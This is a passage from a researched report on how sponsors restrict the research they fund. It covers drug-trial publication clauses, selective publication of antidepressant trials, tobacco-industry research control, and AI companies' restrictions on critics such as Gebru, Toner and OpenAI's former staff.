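| Switzerland, Germany and Canada, 2000–03 | 456 that mentioned an agreement | 393 (86%) |
| Denmark, 2004 | 44 | 41 (93%) |
| Denmark, 2012–13 | 32 with a company as main sponsor | 29 (91%) |

The constraints may have become somewhat milder, even though the total stayed steady. In the 1990s, half the Danish protocols gave the company a veto or ownership of the data. Paludan-Müller and colleagues list no outright vetoes among their 42 trials. In 14 of them, the company could comment but the researchers did not have to comply. In 13 others they had to comply, which is close to an approval clause. A company could delay publication in 21 of the 42. Of the 32 trials with a company as main sponsor, the company owned the data in 19, and the researchers clearly owned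 it in none.

Some of these terms are reasonable. Kasenda and colleagues accept that a researcher at one hospital should sometimes wait to publish, because early results from part of a trial could confuse readers, and that a patent application can justify a short delay. They think neither reason justifies withholding results for good.

In American medical schools, 85% rejected sponsor control over publication, while about 90% of industry protocols in other countries restricted publication. The gap is partly because many of those restrictions were rights of review, which both the schools and the editors accepted. The rest could come from differences between countries, or between a university's policy and the agreements its researchers sign. Nobody seems to have compared such policies and agreements at the same institutions.

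Restrictions depended more on who ran the trial than on when it took place. Of the 417 company-run trials with a publication agreement in Kasenda and colleagues' sample, only 14 left researchers free of any constraint. Where researchers took formal responsibility and a company only helped with drugs, money or logistics, 25 of 39 agreements contained no constraint. The later Danish sample has the same pattern, with 7 of the 10 partly sponsored trials explicitly free of constraints. This may be because whoever takes responsibility for a study probably also writes the first draft of its contract.

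The editors' demand for disclosure worked poorly. Kasenda and colleagues traced 240 published trials whose protocols gave the company a right to review or block the paper. Only 45 of the articles disclosed this, and 177 did not mention it. The other 18 included a statement suggesting that there had been no constraints at all, which an editor could have caught by asking for the protocol.

It is harder to tell how often companies used these clauses. Journals published 61% of the trials whose protocols contained a constraint and 72% of those whose protocols explicitly imposed none. Critics would expect a difference in this direction, but it could easily be due to chance, because only 39 trials were unconstrained. Kasenda's team also did not ask the researchers whether a company had ever stopped or changed a paper. A company may seldom need to if its own employees are among the authors, as they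 were in two thirds of the published articles.

### How selective publication changed the evidence on antidepressants

The best evidence of harm to the public record comes from trials of antidepressants. To sell a drug in the United States, a company must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use in its application, state in advance how it will measure success, and later submit the results. The FDA therefore has a nearly complete set of trials, including the failures. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants, covering 74 trials and 12,564 patients, with what had appeared in journals.

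The FDA had judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, or 51%. Journals published 37 of those 38. The other 36 trials were negative or questionable, and 22 of them were never published. These omissions alone would have raised the positive share to 73% of published trials, or 37 out of 51. But authors also presented 11 of the 14 published negative or questionable trials as positive, so readers saw 48 positive trials out of 51, or 94%.

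The missing trials and the misleading papers each raised the apparent success rate by about 21 percentage points. Only 3 of the 36 unfavourable trials were published as unfavourable. Nine of the 11 misleading papers left out the disappointing result on the measure chosen in advance, and the other two gave it less prominence than a better result on another measure.

The drugs also looked more effective in the journals than they were. Researchers often express a drug's effect as the difference between patients' average results on the drug and on a placebo, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much patients' results vary. By this measure, the average effect was 0.31 in the FDA's files and 0.41 in the journals, about a third higher. The unpublished trials averaged 0.15. The drugs still did better than a placebo, but doctors who relied on journals would have overestimated by how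 much.

Turner and colleagues could not tell whether sponsors and authors had failed to submit papers, editors had rejected them, or both. So the study does not show that approval clauses caused the gap. Banning the clauses might not have closed it, because a company that runs a trial and holds the data can choose not to write the paper. The study does show that giving a regulator the full results does not guarantee that the public will learn about them. For the eight older drugs, Turner's team had to use copies of the FDA's reviews that colleagues had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act.

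### Registration and the duty to post results

The editors' rule and the university bans were meant to change contracts. Registration doesn't change the contract, but it makes it harder to hide that a trial took place. The sponsor enters the trial in a public database before the first patient joins, along with its main outcome and expected completion date. Outsiders can then see which trials have no published results and check whether a paper highlights a different outcome from the one registered.

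The American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, but companies were slow to use it. In 2004 the ICMJE announced that its journals would publish only trials registered in advance. Like the 2001 rule, this relied on companies not knowing beforehand which trials would succeed. A company had to register them all if it wanted to keep the option of publishing the successful ones. Registrations rose by 73% in five months during 2005, but many journals that officially support the policy still publish trials that were registered late or never (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022, *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*).

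In 2007 the US Congress made registration mandatory for many trials of drugs and devices, and required sponsors to post a summary of the results on ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of completion. Results can therefore become public even if no author writes them up and no journal wants them. According to *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a public tracker run by the Bennett Institute at Oxford, detailed regulations followed only in 2016, and the duty to post results took practical effect for trials due to report after January 2018.

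Requiring companies to post results weakens an approval clause but doesn't remove it. If today's law had applied to the Remune trial, Immune Response would have had to post the main results. But Kahn would still have had no better claim to the complete data, and the company could have tried to stop him from publishing his own interpretation. That gap is serious for an overseer whose most important finding is a judgement.

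### Did the public record improve?

Turner and colleagues repeated their comparison in 2022 for four antidepressants that the FDA had approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA's files contained 30 relevant trials with 13,747 patients.

| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the FDA's files | 74 | 30 |
| Positive, according to the FDA | 38 (51%) | 15 (50%) |
| Trials that appeared in journals | 51 | 24 |
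| Positive, according to the journals | 48 (94%) | 17 (71%) |
| Unfavourable trials reported as unfavourable | 3 of 36 (8%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Average effect in the FDA's files | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Average effect in the journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

The improvement in reporting unfavourable trials is large but varies by drug. It is large even though the follow-up counts the older trials slightly differently, as 4 of 37. For the two newest drugs, levomilnacipran and vortioxetine, the published papers agreed with the FDA on every trial. None of the five unfavourable trials of vilazodone was published. The makers of a fourth drug, desvenlafaxine, combined two failed trials in a single paper, changed the planned statistical method, and reported a positive result.

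The trial list in the follow-up allows a rough test of registration's effect. Eight of the 15 unfavourable trials have a registry number, and all eight were published in a journal, six presented as plainly unfavourable and two in the combined desvenlafaxine paper. Of the seven without a registry number, six were never published. This fits with registration discouraging companies from withholding trials, but five of the six unpublished trials tested vilazodone, so decisions about that one drug could explain most of the pattern.

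Turner and colleagues cite a comparison of drugs for diabetes and heart disease that also found less selective publication among those approved after the 2007 law than among those approved before it. They think the policy changes probably played a major part, though they acknowledge that lawsuits and bad publicity might have produced much of the improvement anyway. Their own 2008 paper was part of that publicity. Both antidepressant studies looked only at whether the drugs worked, so they provide little evidence about whether the reporting of safety results improved.

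### Who enforces the rules?

The journals' rules work only if editors are willing to refuse papers. Editors have little influence over a company that does not want to publish, and some reason to be lenient with one that offers them an important trial. The duty to post results covers trials that nobody wants to publish, but a regulator has to enforce it.

For years the FDA hardly enforced the requirement to report trial results. According to McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*, the agency can publicly declare a sponsor noncompliant and seek a fine of up to $10,000 for all the violations in one proceeding, and government funders can withhold grants. If the sponsor still does not comply within 30 days of being notified, the law allows up to $10,000 more for each further day. A full year of these daily fines would total $3.65 million, which would matter to a university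 but not much to the maker of a drug as lucrative as Synthroid. By 2022 the government could have collected more than $5 billion in fines, according to Turner and colleagues, who blamed the weak enforcement on a lack of political will.

The FDA usually begins with a warning called a pre-notice. Between 2013 and April 2026 it sent 232 pre-notices and only eight formal notices of noncompliance, the first in 2021, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*. Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a campaign group, petitioned the agency to do more. The FDA agreed to make its pre-notices public but would not commit to imposing fines, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

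The FDA became more active in 2026. On 30 March it wrote to more than 2,200 sponsors and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that seemed to lack required results or had not completed the registry's quality checks, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2,200 Sponsors Regarding Unpublished Clinical Trial*. The agency's analysis had found no submitted results for 29.6% of the trials it examined. King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* points out that the FDA did not disclose which years these trials came from, so readers cannot tell from the figure whether compliance is improving. In October the agency went further and sent noncompliance letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex, according to Russo's *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (2026). GMJ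 News' *European regulators move to enforce clinical trial transparency rules* (2026) reports that the European Medicines Agency also began enforcing the EU's own disclosure law, and that its speed surprised campaigners.

Compliance is better when a regulator expects specific results. When the FDA approves a drug, it often asks the company for further studies or accepts a promise to do them. A July 2026 study in *JAMA Network Open* found that companies had completed this work for nearly nine in ten of these drugs and that the vast majority of the results were public, according to RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results*. These companies still had a product to sell and a regulator to deal with, so they had more reason to care what the FDA thought than a company that has abandoned a failed drug.

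The FDA could write to 2,200 sponsors because a public registry listed their trials, but no similar list exists for publication clauses. Gøtzsche and colleagues proposed in 2006 that protocols and publication agreements be made public, and Kasenda and colleagues made a similar proposal ten years later. Companies have resisted even partial openness. When researchers obtained another set of protocols, sponsors had blacked out many passages, and the sections on data ownership and publication rights were among the most heavily redacted, according to the medical news service MDedge. Paludan-Müller and colleagues had to sign confidentiality agreements to read documents from the 42 trials they studied, so they could not publish detailed examples of the clauses they found.

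## How did tobacco companies control the research they paid for?

The big American cigarette makers paid for much of their outside research through bodies that promised scientists complete freedom, and most of the scientists they funded this way could publish what they found. The companies still got much of what they wanted, largely by choosing which questions to fund. They could also block publication of work they commissioned by contract or did in their own laboratories, including some of the research most likely to hurt them in court. Reforms like those journals and universities tried with drug companies would therefore have removed only part of the tobacco companies' control.

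### The Tobacco Industry Research Committee

By late 1953, several studies had linked cigarettes to lung cancer. The heads of the largest American tobacco companies turned to John W. Hill, who ran the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill convinced them that paying for science would serve them better than shunning it and could help them spread doubt. In January 1954 the companies announced the Tobacco Industry Research Committee in *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers*, an advertisement that ran in more than 400 newspapers. They promised a research director of unquestioned integrity and an advisory board of scientists with no interest in the cigarette business.

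The public relations firm Hill & Knowlton housed the new Tobacco Industry Research Committee one floor below its own offices in the Empire State Building, and one of the firm's staff became the committee's executive director, according to a newspaper investigation quoted in The Parrot and the Igloo. The committee became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964.

The council's grant programme looked much like that of any other research funder. University scientists proposed projects, a Scientific Advisory Board rated them, and the scientific director made the final choice, usually following the board. Harmon McAllister, a former vice president of the council, gave the fullest defence of its record when he testified for the companies in a lawsuit brought by the US government (*Joint Defendants' Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D.*). He pointed out that for 45 years the council's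 policy said it wanted scientists to work "with the greatest freedom, without domination of any kind". It gave 1,335 grants to about 1,200 researchers, who published more than 6,400 articles. McAllister knew of no grantee who had ever accused the council of blocking a paper.

McAllister was defending his employer of 21 years, but anyone can check the articles, and some were unwelcome to a cigarette company. In 1963 Peter Knapp, a grantee in Boston, described heavy smokers as "true addicts", 25 years before the US Surgeon General called smoking addictive. Other grantees linked smoking during pregnancy to low birth weight, or suggested how smoke might cause emphysema. The council listed such papers in its annual reports.

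But grantees had freedom only after the council had chosen their projects. Critics complained that much of the research had little to do with whether cigarettes make people ill, and the companies' lawyers questioned McAllister about this at length. It is hard to prove bias from a single refusal. In 1980 Neal Benowitz, a nicotine researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, asked for money to study cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine. The board thought the proposal good enough to fund but ranked it below the 30 that received money. One reviewer praised the applicants but doubted that cotinine mattered much. The refusal may have been an honest scientific judgement, since every funder turns down good proposals. A steady preference for subjects harmless to the companies would show only across hundreds of decisions, each of which could have a respectable reason.

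### The lawyers' special projects

The council also ran 120 "special projects" outside the ordinary grant programme, and company lawyers helped to choose them. Internal papers from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson became public in the 1990s. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (JAMA, 1995) used them to show that lawyers helped to select outside projects and that scientific merit counted for little in the choice. The companies used the results for publicity, to draw attention away from tobacco as a cause of disease, and to influence policymakers, sometimes secretly.

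Most of the scientists on special projects published too. McAllister counted more than 300 publications and public presentations, and said that at least 25 of the projects paid for things like literature reviews or conference travel instead of original research. Some of the articles thanked the council for its support, as an ordinary grantee's article would, so readers could not tell from the acknowledgment alone whether scientists or lawyers had chosen the project.

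*Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry*, another JAMA paper based on the Brown & Williamson documents, found that the lawyers also steered scientists away from particular lines of research. The paper treats this as a sign of bad faith, because a company that really doubted that smoking was harmful or addictive would have had nothing to fear from the results. That goes a little too far, since a company facing lawsuits might avoid a study simply because it expected a jury to misunderstand it. The stronger evidence of bad faith in the same documents is that Brown & Williamson and its parent company had privately recognised by the early 1960s that nicotine was addictive.

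### Freddy Homburger's hamsters

Between about 1970 and the early 1980s, the council also hired laboratories under some 30 contracts, mostly related to experiments in which animals breathed cigarette smoke. The council owned the results, and the contracts contained an approval clause. Robert Hockett, one of the council's senior scientists, told a contractor in 1972 that this clause gave the council a right to comment on drafts and "a limited control over the timing of their release", so that nobody would misread early findings.

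The council spent about $15 million on contracts, less than 5% of the $317 million it spent on research. But the contracts covered inhalation experiments, which were among the most dangerous to the companies because they could show directly whether smoke gave animals cancer. The council had an innocent reason to use contracts, since the experiments took years and needed specially built smoking machines, and the government's National Cancer Institute used contracts for similar work. Even so, the president of American Tobacco, Robert Heimann, complained in 1977 that the change to contracts "bastardizes a fine concept of objectivity". The council's chairman replied that the advisory board examined contracts as carefully as grants.

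Homburger, a cancer specialist, headed a commercial laboratory in Massachusetts that exposed hamsters to smoke for the council from 1970 to 1973. About half of the hamsters developed cancer, according to SourceWatch's *Freddy Homburger*. The council said the smoking machine did too much damage and wanted it redesigned. It also denied that the animals had clear-cut, invasive cancer. R.J. Reynolds, one of the council's member companies, studied the machines and found no real problem, but said nobody could use its findings. WordDisk's *Freddy Homburger* adds that the council forbade Homburger to publish, at least for a time. In October 1973 the advisory board decided not to extend the contract.

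This is weaker evidence of suppression than the record in the Synthroid case. SourceWatch and WordDisk are wikis, and SourceWatch relies partly on Homburger's own later account. The council's approval clause also did not keep the experiments secret for long. Homburger and his colleagues had published a paper on smoke-exposed hamsters in the *Journal of the National Cancer Institute* by October 1974, and McAllister counted at least half a dozen articles from the contract work. The council may have delayed Homburger, or pressured him over the word "cancer", but been unable or unwilling to stop him. The end of the contract is even harder to interpret, because a sponsor can always say it has better uses for its money.

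Homburger's later work was evidence against the council's scientific objection. In *Cigarette Smoke Inhalation Studies in Inbred Syrian Golden Hamsters*, Bernfeld, Homburger and colleagues (1979) exposed a susceptible strain to smoke for 59 to 80 weeks. Cancer of the larynx developed in 47.4% of the animals, and in 36.8% it was invasive. McAllister could still say that the council had failed to find an animal model of lung cancer, because these hamsters had cancer in the throat.

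### Victor DeNoble and Paul Mele at Philip Morris

Philip Morris had much more power over scientists on its own payroll. In 1980 it hired DeNoble, an experimental psychologist, to set up an animal laboratory in Richmond, Virginia, where he worked with Mele. They were looking for a substitute for nicotine that would have the same effect on the brain without straining the heart. DeNoble described what happened in sworn testimony for the government, *Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D.*

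In one experiment, rats repeatedly pressed a lever that delivered nicotine into a vein. They stopped when the researchers gave them a drug that blocks nicotine in the brain, but continued when given one that blocks it only in the rest of the body. This showed that the rats wanted nicotine for its effect on the brain, but did not prove that nicotine was addictive. DeNoble testified that the effect was weaker than cocaine's, and that a rat's willingness to work for a drug is only one sign that people might abuse it. Other laboratories had already published similar but less cleanly designed experiments.

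When DeNoble briefed Philip Morris executives in New York in 1982, the only question he got was why the company should "risk a billion dollar industry on rats pressing a lever". The company approved the paper in January 1983, after a review that included its lawyers. The journal *Psychopharmacology* accepted it and planned to print it that September. In July, managers told DeNoble to withdraw it, and they stopped him from presenting the work at a conference. He remembered being told that the subject was sensitive and the timing wrong.

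On 5 April 1984 the company closed the laboratory without warning and told DeNoble to kill the animals. He said he was told the research conflicted with the industry's position in litigation. He and Mele then tried to publish from outside the company, but they had signed confidentiality agreements when they were hired, and DeNoble's had no end date. In 1985 the company refused them permission to publish. After they spoke at two conferences in 1986, its lawyers sent warnings, and in the second they told DeNoble that "The Company cannot tolerate this type of conduct". By then the two had sent papers to *Psychopharmacology* again. One, on where nicotine acts in the brain, had already gone to press. DeNoble withdrew the lever paper for the second time, and it was still unpublished when he testified about two decades later.

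Deseret News reported in 1994 that Philip Morris denied censoring DeNoble's research in general and noted that it had let him publish some nicotine studies, but would not comment on the withdrawn paper. DeNoble's account suggests that the company chose studies whose results suited it. He said managers encouraged him to publish only one study, in which rats showed no change in behaviour when they stopped receiving nicotine, which suggested that they were not physically dependent. A 1983 memo recommending him for promotion called this his most important result for the company and the industry. Readers of the journals would have had no way to notice this selective publication.

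DeNoble accepted that a company may hold back research on a product until it has its patents. He objected that the lever paper revealed nothing about a product and that the company simply disliked the result.

The public learned about the paper when the head of the FDA disclosed its existence at a congressional hearing in March 1994. The committee's chairman, Henry Waxman, released it, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). When FDA investigators first contacted DeNoble that February, he told them he was bound to secrecy. Congress then freed him from the agreement, according to SourceWatch's *Victor J. DeNoble*, and he and Mele testified on 28 April, eleven years after the journal accepted the paper.

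### The Center for Indoor Air Research

In the 1980s the argument moved on to the harm from passive smoking, which is breathing other people's cigarette smoke. In 1988 Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard founded the Center for Indoor Air Research, which paid for research on tobacco smoke and other things people breathe indoors.

A broad remit like this lets a funder draw attention away from its product without publishing anything false. *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Respond to Smoke-Free Policies in Multi-Unit Housing* describes how Philip Morris attributed children's breathing problems to damp, infections, heredity and gas cooking, and how the center paid for research that played down the effect of smoke on people in inner-city housing. Damp can make a child wheeze, but if a funder pays for ten studies of damp and none of smoke, the homes will seem to have a problem with damp rather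 than smoke.

The center also supported a study of smoke exposure in 16 American cities. The researchers reported that people breathed in less smoke at work than at home, and companies cited the study in their campaign against workplace smoking bans. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* found that the study was meant to prevent such bans, and that nobody had clearly disclosed how far R.J. Reynolds was involved in designing and running it. The paper also found that the analysis was seriously flawed because the researchers had grouped workplaces that restricted smoking with workplaces that did not.

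To see why that matters, suppose seven offices out of ten ban smoking and have no smoke in the air, while the other three have 10 units each. The average office has 3 units, which looks better than a home with 5. But people in the three smoky offices breathe in twice as much smoke as they would in that home, and they are the people a ban would protect.

Disclosing who paid for a study does not help readers much if they do not know how much control the funder had over it. After a Japanese study linked passive smoking to lung cancer in 1981, the tobacco industry paid for a study to counter it. The published article disclosed the funding. But according to research by Mi-Kyung Hong and Lisa Bero that Rampton describes, the article did not mention that an industry scientist, an industry consultant and the law firm Covington & Burling had made key decisions about the method.

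### Who concluded that passive smoking was harmless?

*Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, a 1998 JAMA paper by Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero, covered 106 English-language reviews published from 1980 to 1995. Two assessors judged the reviews' quality without knowing who had written them or what the study was testing. Barnes and Bero counted authors as affiliated with the tobacco industry if they were known to have taken its money or joined in activities it sponsored.

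| Authors of the review | Reviews | Concluded that passive smoking is not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliated with the industry | 31 | 29 (94%) |
| No known affiliation | 75 | 10 (13%) |

Barnes and Bero then allowed for each review's quality, topic, year and whether it was peer reviewed. Of the factors they tested, only industry affiliation explained the conclusions. The odds that a review would find no harm were about 88 times as high if its authors had industry ties. That estimate is very imprecise because only two affiliated reviews found harm, but even the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, which runs from about 16 to 477, is a large difference.

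The study shows that a reader could have predicted a review's conclusion from its authors' connections, but not that anybody suppressed a review. The companies may have looked for scientists who already doubted the evidence, or their money and contact with them may have changed what scientists believed. Some authors may also have dropped a review that was turning out badly for the sponsor, which would be suppression, but a sample of published reviews would not include those. The ten reviews by authors with no known ties show that someone could reach the same conclusion without being paid.

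These distinctions probably mattered less to a reader in 1995 than they would to a historian. If an industry pays only people who already agree with it, the published reviews will favor the industry even if all of those people write sincerely and publish freely.

### What the court found in 2006

The US government sued the companies in 1999 under a racketeering law, which covers organised and repeated fraud. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (2006), Judge Gladys Kessler treated the research committee and its successor as part of the scheme, and called the committee a "sophisticated public relations apparatus" for denying the harms of smoking. She discussed the special projects as research "directed by defendants' executives and lawyers", along with lawyer-controlled accounts and witness preparation. CNNMoney (2006) quoted her as saying that lawyers had "played an absolutely central role"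 in the fraud.

She found that over about fifty years the defendants had "suppressed, concealed, and terminated scientific research" and destroyed documents. They did so to protect their public positions, defend themselves against lawsuits and avoid regulation, according to a passage that Blackstone Today (2009) reproduces. She attributed these acts to different companies at different times and did not find that every company had done all of them. She also does not accuse the council in this passage of censoring its ordinary grantees, so her judgment conflicts less with McAllister's testimony than it first seems to.

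California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies* reported that the judge held Philip Morris, Reynolds American, Lorillard and British American Tobacco liable, among others, but not Liggett. According to the U.S. Surgeon General, an appeals court upheld part of the judgment in 2009, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case the next year.

A 1998 legal settlement required the companies to dissolve the council, the center and their lobbying arm, the Tobacco Institute. But in 2000 Philip Morris started a new programme of outside grants, and by 2005 three of the programme's six advisers had connections to the old center. The 2006 judgment forbade the companies to recreate the form or function of the dissolved bodies, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* It was sensible to include function, because a company can easily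 give an old body a new name.

### How far does the comparison with AI go?

AI companies differ from the tobacco companies in important ways. Kessler found that the cigarette makers had conspired to commit fraud and used research to support it, and no court has found anything similar about an AI developer. Some developers have also let outsiders publish unwelcome conclusions, as Anthropic did when METR disagreed with it about a warning threshold.

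But a company can control research through the choice of questions without fraud or even bad intentions. It may point evaluators towards the risks it understands best, or refuse access to a system because its engineers are busy. This can affect the public as much as a veto. In the invented example of 100 AI models, an overseer who could examine everything found 16 of the 20 faulty ones. Suppose the overseer may publish everything it writes, but the companies allow only questions that could reveal a quarter of those 16 faults. The public then reads 4 critical reports, the same number as when the companies blocked three quarters of the critical reports, and learns just as little from the overseer's silence about the other models.

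An overseer's right to publish should cover what it asked to examine and was refused, as well as what it found. If the overseer can say which questions were off limits, readers know not to take silence on those subjects as reassurance. Tobacco grantees, by contrast, could not have given readers this information, because each knew about only one project and none could see which proposals the council had turned down.

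The tobacco companies also never controlled access to the main evidence, because public agencies and charities could study smokers without a cigarette maker's permission. The case against smoking therefore kept growing while the council spent its money on other subjects. An AI company can more easily prevent a question from being studied, because nobody outside the company can test an unreleased model without its help. This is a strong reason to let someone other than the developer decide what evaluators examine, even if the evaluators have a broad right to publish.

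## Have AI companies restricted criticism by their own researchers and board members?

AI companies have more power over their staff than over outside evaluators, because they can dismiss employees and often control much of their wealth. Google and OpenAI have both used this power in ways that restricted criticism. The clearest case is the contracts OpenAI gave departing staff until 2024, because the contracts are now public and the company has withdrawn the terms. Most other cases depend on one side's account of a private meeting or an internal review. OpenAI has still not explained what the three safety researchers it dismissed in October 2026 did wrong.

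### Google and Timnit Gebru

In 2020 Gebru co-led a Google team that studied the ethics of AI. With colleagues and outside academics, she wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about large language models, which Google was already using in its search engine. The paper warned that these models use a lot of energy, absorb prejudice from text on the internet, and produce fluent sentences that readers mistake for understanding. That November, a manager told her to withdraw the paper from a conference or remove the Google authors' names. Gebru asked who had objected and why, and said that if Google would not meet her conditions, she would agree a date to leave. On 2 December Google replied that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect. Gebru has always said that Google fired her.

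Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that the authors had submitted the paper for internal review only a day before the deadline, and that the company needed two weeks to review it. He also said it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Google objected separately to an email in which Gebru criticised its record on diversity, so the paper may not have been the only reason for its decision.

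Dean's scientific objections were reasonable for a referee to make, but authors usually deal with missing references by adding them. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, wrote that internal reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. The paper appeared in March 2021 with a note that some of its seven authors had to remove their names at their employer's request.

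Later that December, Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (Dave and Dastin, 2020) reported a wider policy. Google now expected researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before starting work on certain topics, including face analysis and categorising people by race, gender or politics. Three employees said this "sensitive topics" review had started in June. It was in addition to the standard review, which looked for problems such as leaked trade secrets.

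Reuters described three papers that Google's reviewers had tried to make less critical. A draft of one, about the systems that recommend videos and other content, warned of disinformation and political polarisation. A senior manager told the researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone", and the published version described how such systems could promote accurate information and fairness. In another, researchers reported that language models could reproduce personal data and copyrighted text, but they removed a passage about the legal risks. A third team toned down a remark about mistakes by Google Translate.

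Google declined to comment. The manager who asked for a positive tone had added that this "doesn't mean we should hide from the real challenges" (also quoted in Android Central's *Google wanted AI researchers to 'strike a positive tone' on the company*). A company's lawyers understandably fear a staff paper that suggests the company is breaking the law, because anyone suing it would quote the paper. Even so, the finding about recommendation systems was nearly reversed in the published paper, and readers had no way to know that.

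### Helen Toner and OpenAI's board

Toner researched AI policy at Georgetown University and sat on the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI. In October 2023 she and two colleagues published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper on how governments and companies can make their promises believable. The paper praised Anthropic for delaying the release of its chatbot and contrasted this with the "frantic corner-cutting" that the release of ChatGPT appeared to have set off at other companies.

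Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained to Toner about the paper and then wrote to colleagues about it. The New York Times reported that he called the paper dangerous to OpenAI at a time when the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company, and said any criticism from a board member carried a lot of weight. Toner defended the paper as an academic analysis. She later said that Altman had lied to other directors to get her off the board.

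The board dismissed Altman on 17 November, and when he returned a few days later, Toner gave up her seat. Her departure should not be attributed to the paper. By her own account, the directors were already discussing Altman's dismissal before he tried to remove her, because they had stopped trusting what he told them. In March 2024 Altman apologised for how he had dealt with a former board member he believed was harming OpenAI, and said he should have shown "more grace and care". When Toner repeated her criticisms that May, OpenAI's new chairman, Bret Taylor, said he was disappointed and pointed to a law firm's review, which had found that the old board had not dismissed Altman out of concern about product safety.

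Most chief executives would object if a director publicly compared the company unfavourably with a competitor during an investigation, and most boards would sympathise. But OpenAI's board had a legal duty to the non-profit's mission of benefiting humanity, and it existed partly to restrain the company, so its directors had a better claim than ordinary ones to say publicly that a release did harm. If Toner's account is right, Altman tried to remove her from the board because she had published criticism, although he did not suppress the paper, which stayed in print.

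### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as its systems became more capable. OpenAI gave him a general release to sign, in which a departing employee gives up legal claims against the employer. The release included a lifelong non-disparagement agreement and forbade him to reveal that the agreement existed. He refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him equity worth about 85% of his family's wealth.

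OpenAI paid its staff partly in units that gave them a share of the company's future profits. Staff earned, or "vested", these units over several years. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper published contract terms in Vox that required departing employees to sign the release within 60 days or lose their vested units. OpenAI was threatening to take back pay that people had already earned, whereas a company with an ordinary severance agreement offers extra money in return for silence. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from the occasional sales in which people turned their units into cash, so someone who kept the units might still never get any money for them.

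Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said the provision should not have been in any document, he had not known about it, and he was embarrassed. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Altman may have signed them without reading them closely, but the company had been using such agreements since at least 2019. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity. It also released them from their non-disparagement agreements, except where the company had promised not to disparage them in return.

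OpenAI never carried out the threat, but that is a weak defence, because the threat could deter criticism without being carried out. The ban on mentioning the agreement made the problem worse, because outsiders could not tell whether a former researcher had nothing bad to say about OpenAI or was afraid of losing several years' pay.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of leading AI companies published an open letter asking the companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements to silence concerns about risk, and to let staff raise such concerns publicly if internal channels failed. OpenAI answered that "rigorous debate is crucial", and Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* notes that the company had also set up an anonymous hotline for employees. A hotline makes it safer to report problems inside the company, but it doesn't help employees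 who want to publish their criticism.

### What other companies asked departing staff to sign

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement agreements, though it had never tied them to vested equity. In July 2024 one of its founders, Sam McCandlish, wrote on the forum LessWrong that the company had included them by default in severance agreements and in employment contracts outside the United States. He said that their routine use conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had been removing them since June, shortly after the OpenAI story broke. He promised that Anthropic would not enforce existing agreements against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns.

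He also said that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and regretted that some agreements had been unclear on this. Neel Nanda, a former Anthropic researcher whom the company had by then released from his agreement, replied that the agreement had been quite explicit that he could not mention it.

A promise not to enforce a contract is less secure than a release from it, because later managers could change their minds. The promise also covers only safety, and people can disagree about whether a complaint about the company's lobbying, for example, is about safety. But Anthropic's former employees had risked a lawsuit or their severance pay, while OpenAI's had risked losing most of what they owned.

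Other developers seem to have said less about their exit terms. They could still have restrictive terms, because an agreement that forbids people to mention it becomes known only when someone breaks it or the company drops it.

### Research that never came out

Exit agreements affect people who leave a company, but managers can also decline to approve papers by current employees. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI staff who tried to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI had felt a "chilling effect", and that its communications and lobbying teams had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

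Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on how to prepare for such systems, made a milder complaint when he resigned in October 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that he found the limits on what he could say in published research increasingly restrictive. He attributed this partly to OpenAI's fame, writing that so many people reviewed its output from so many angles that he found it hard to publish on everything he cared about. He also thought some limits were reasonable and had helped write OpenAI's publication policies. OpenAI said it supported his decision to continue his research elsewhere, and he later led the work on *Frontier AI Auditing*.

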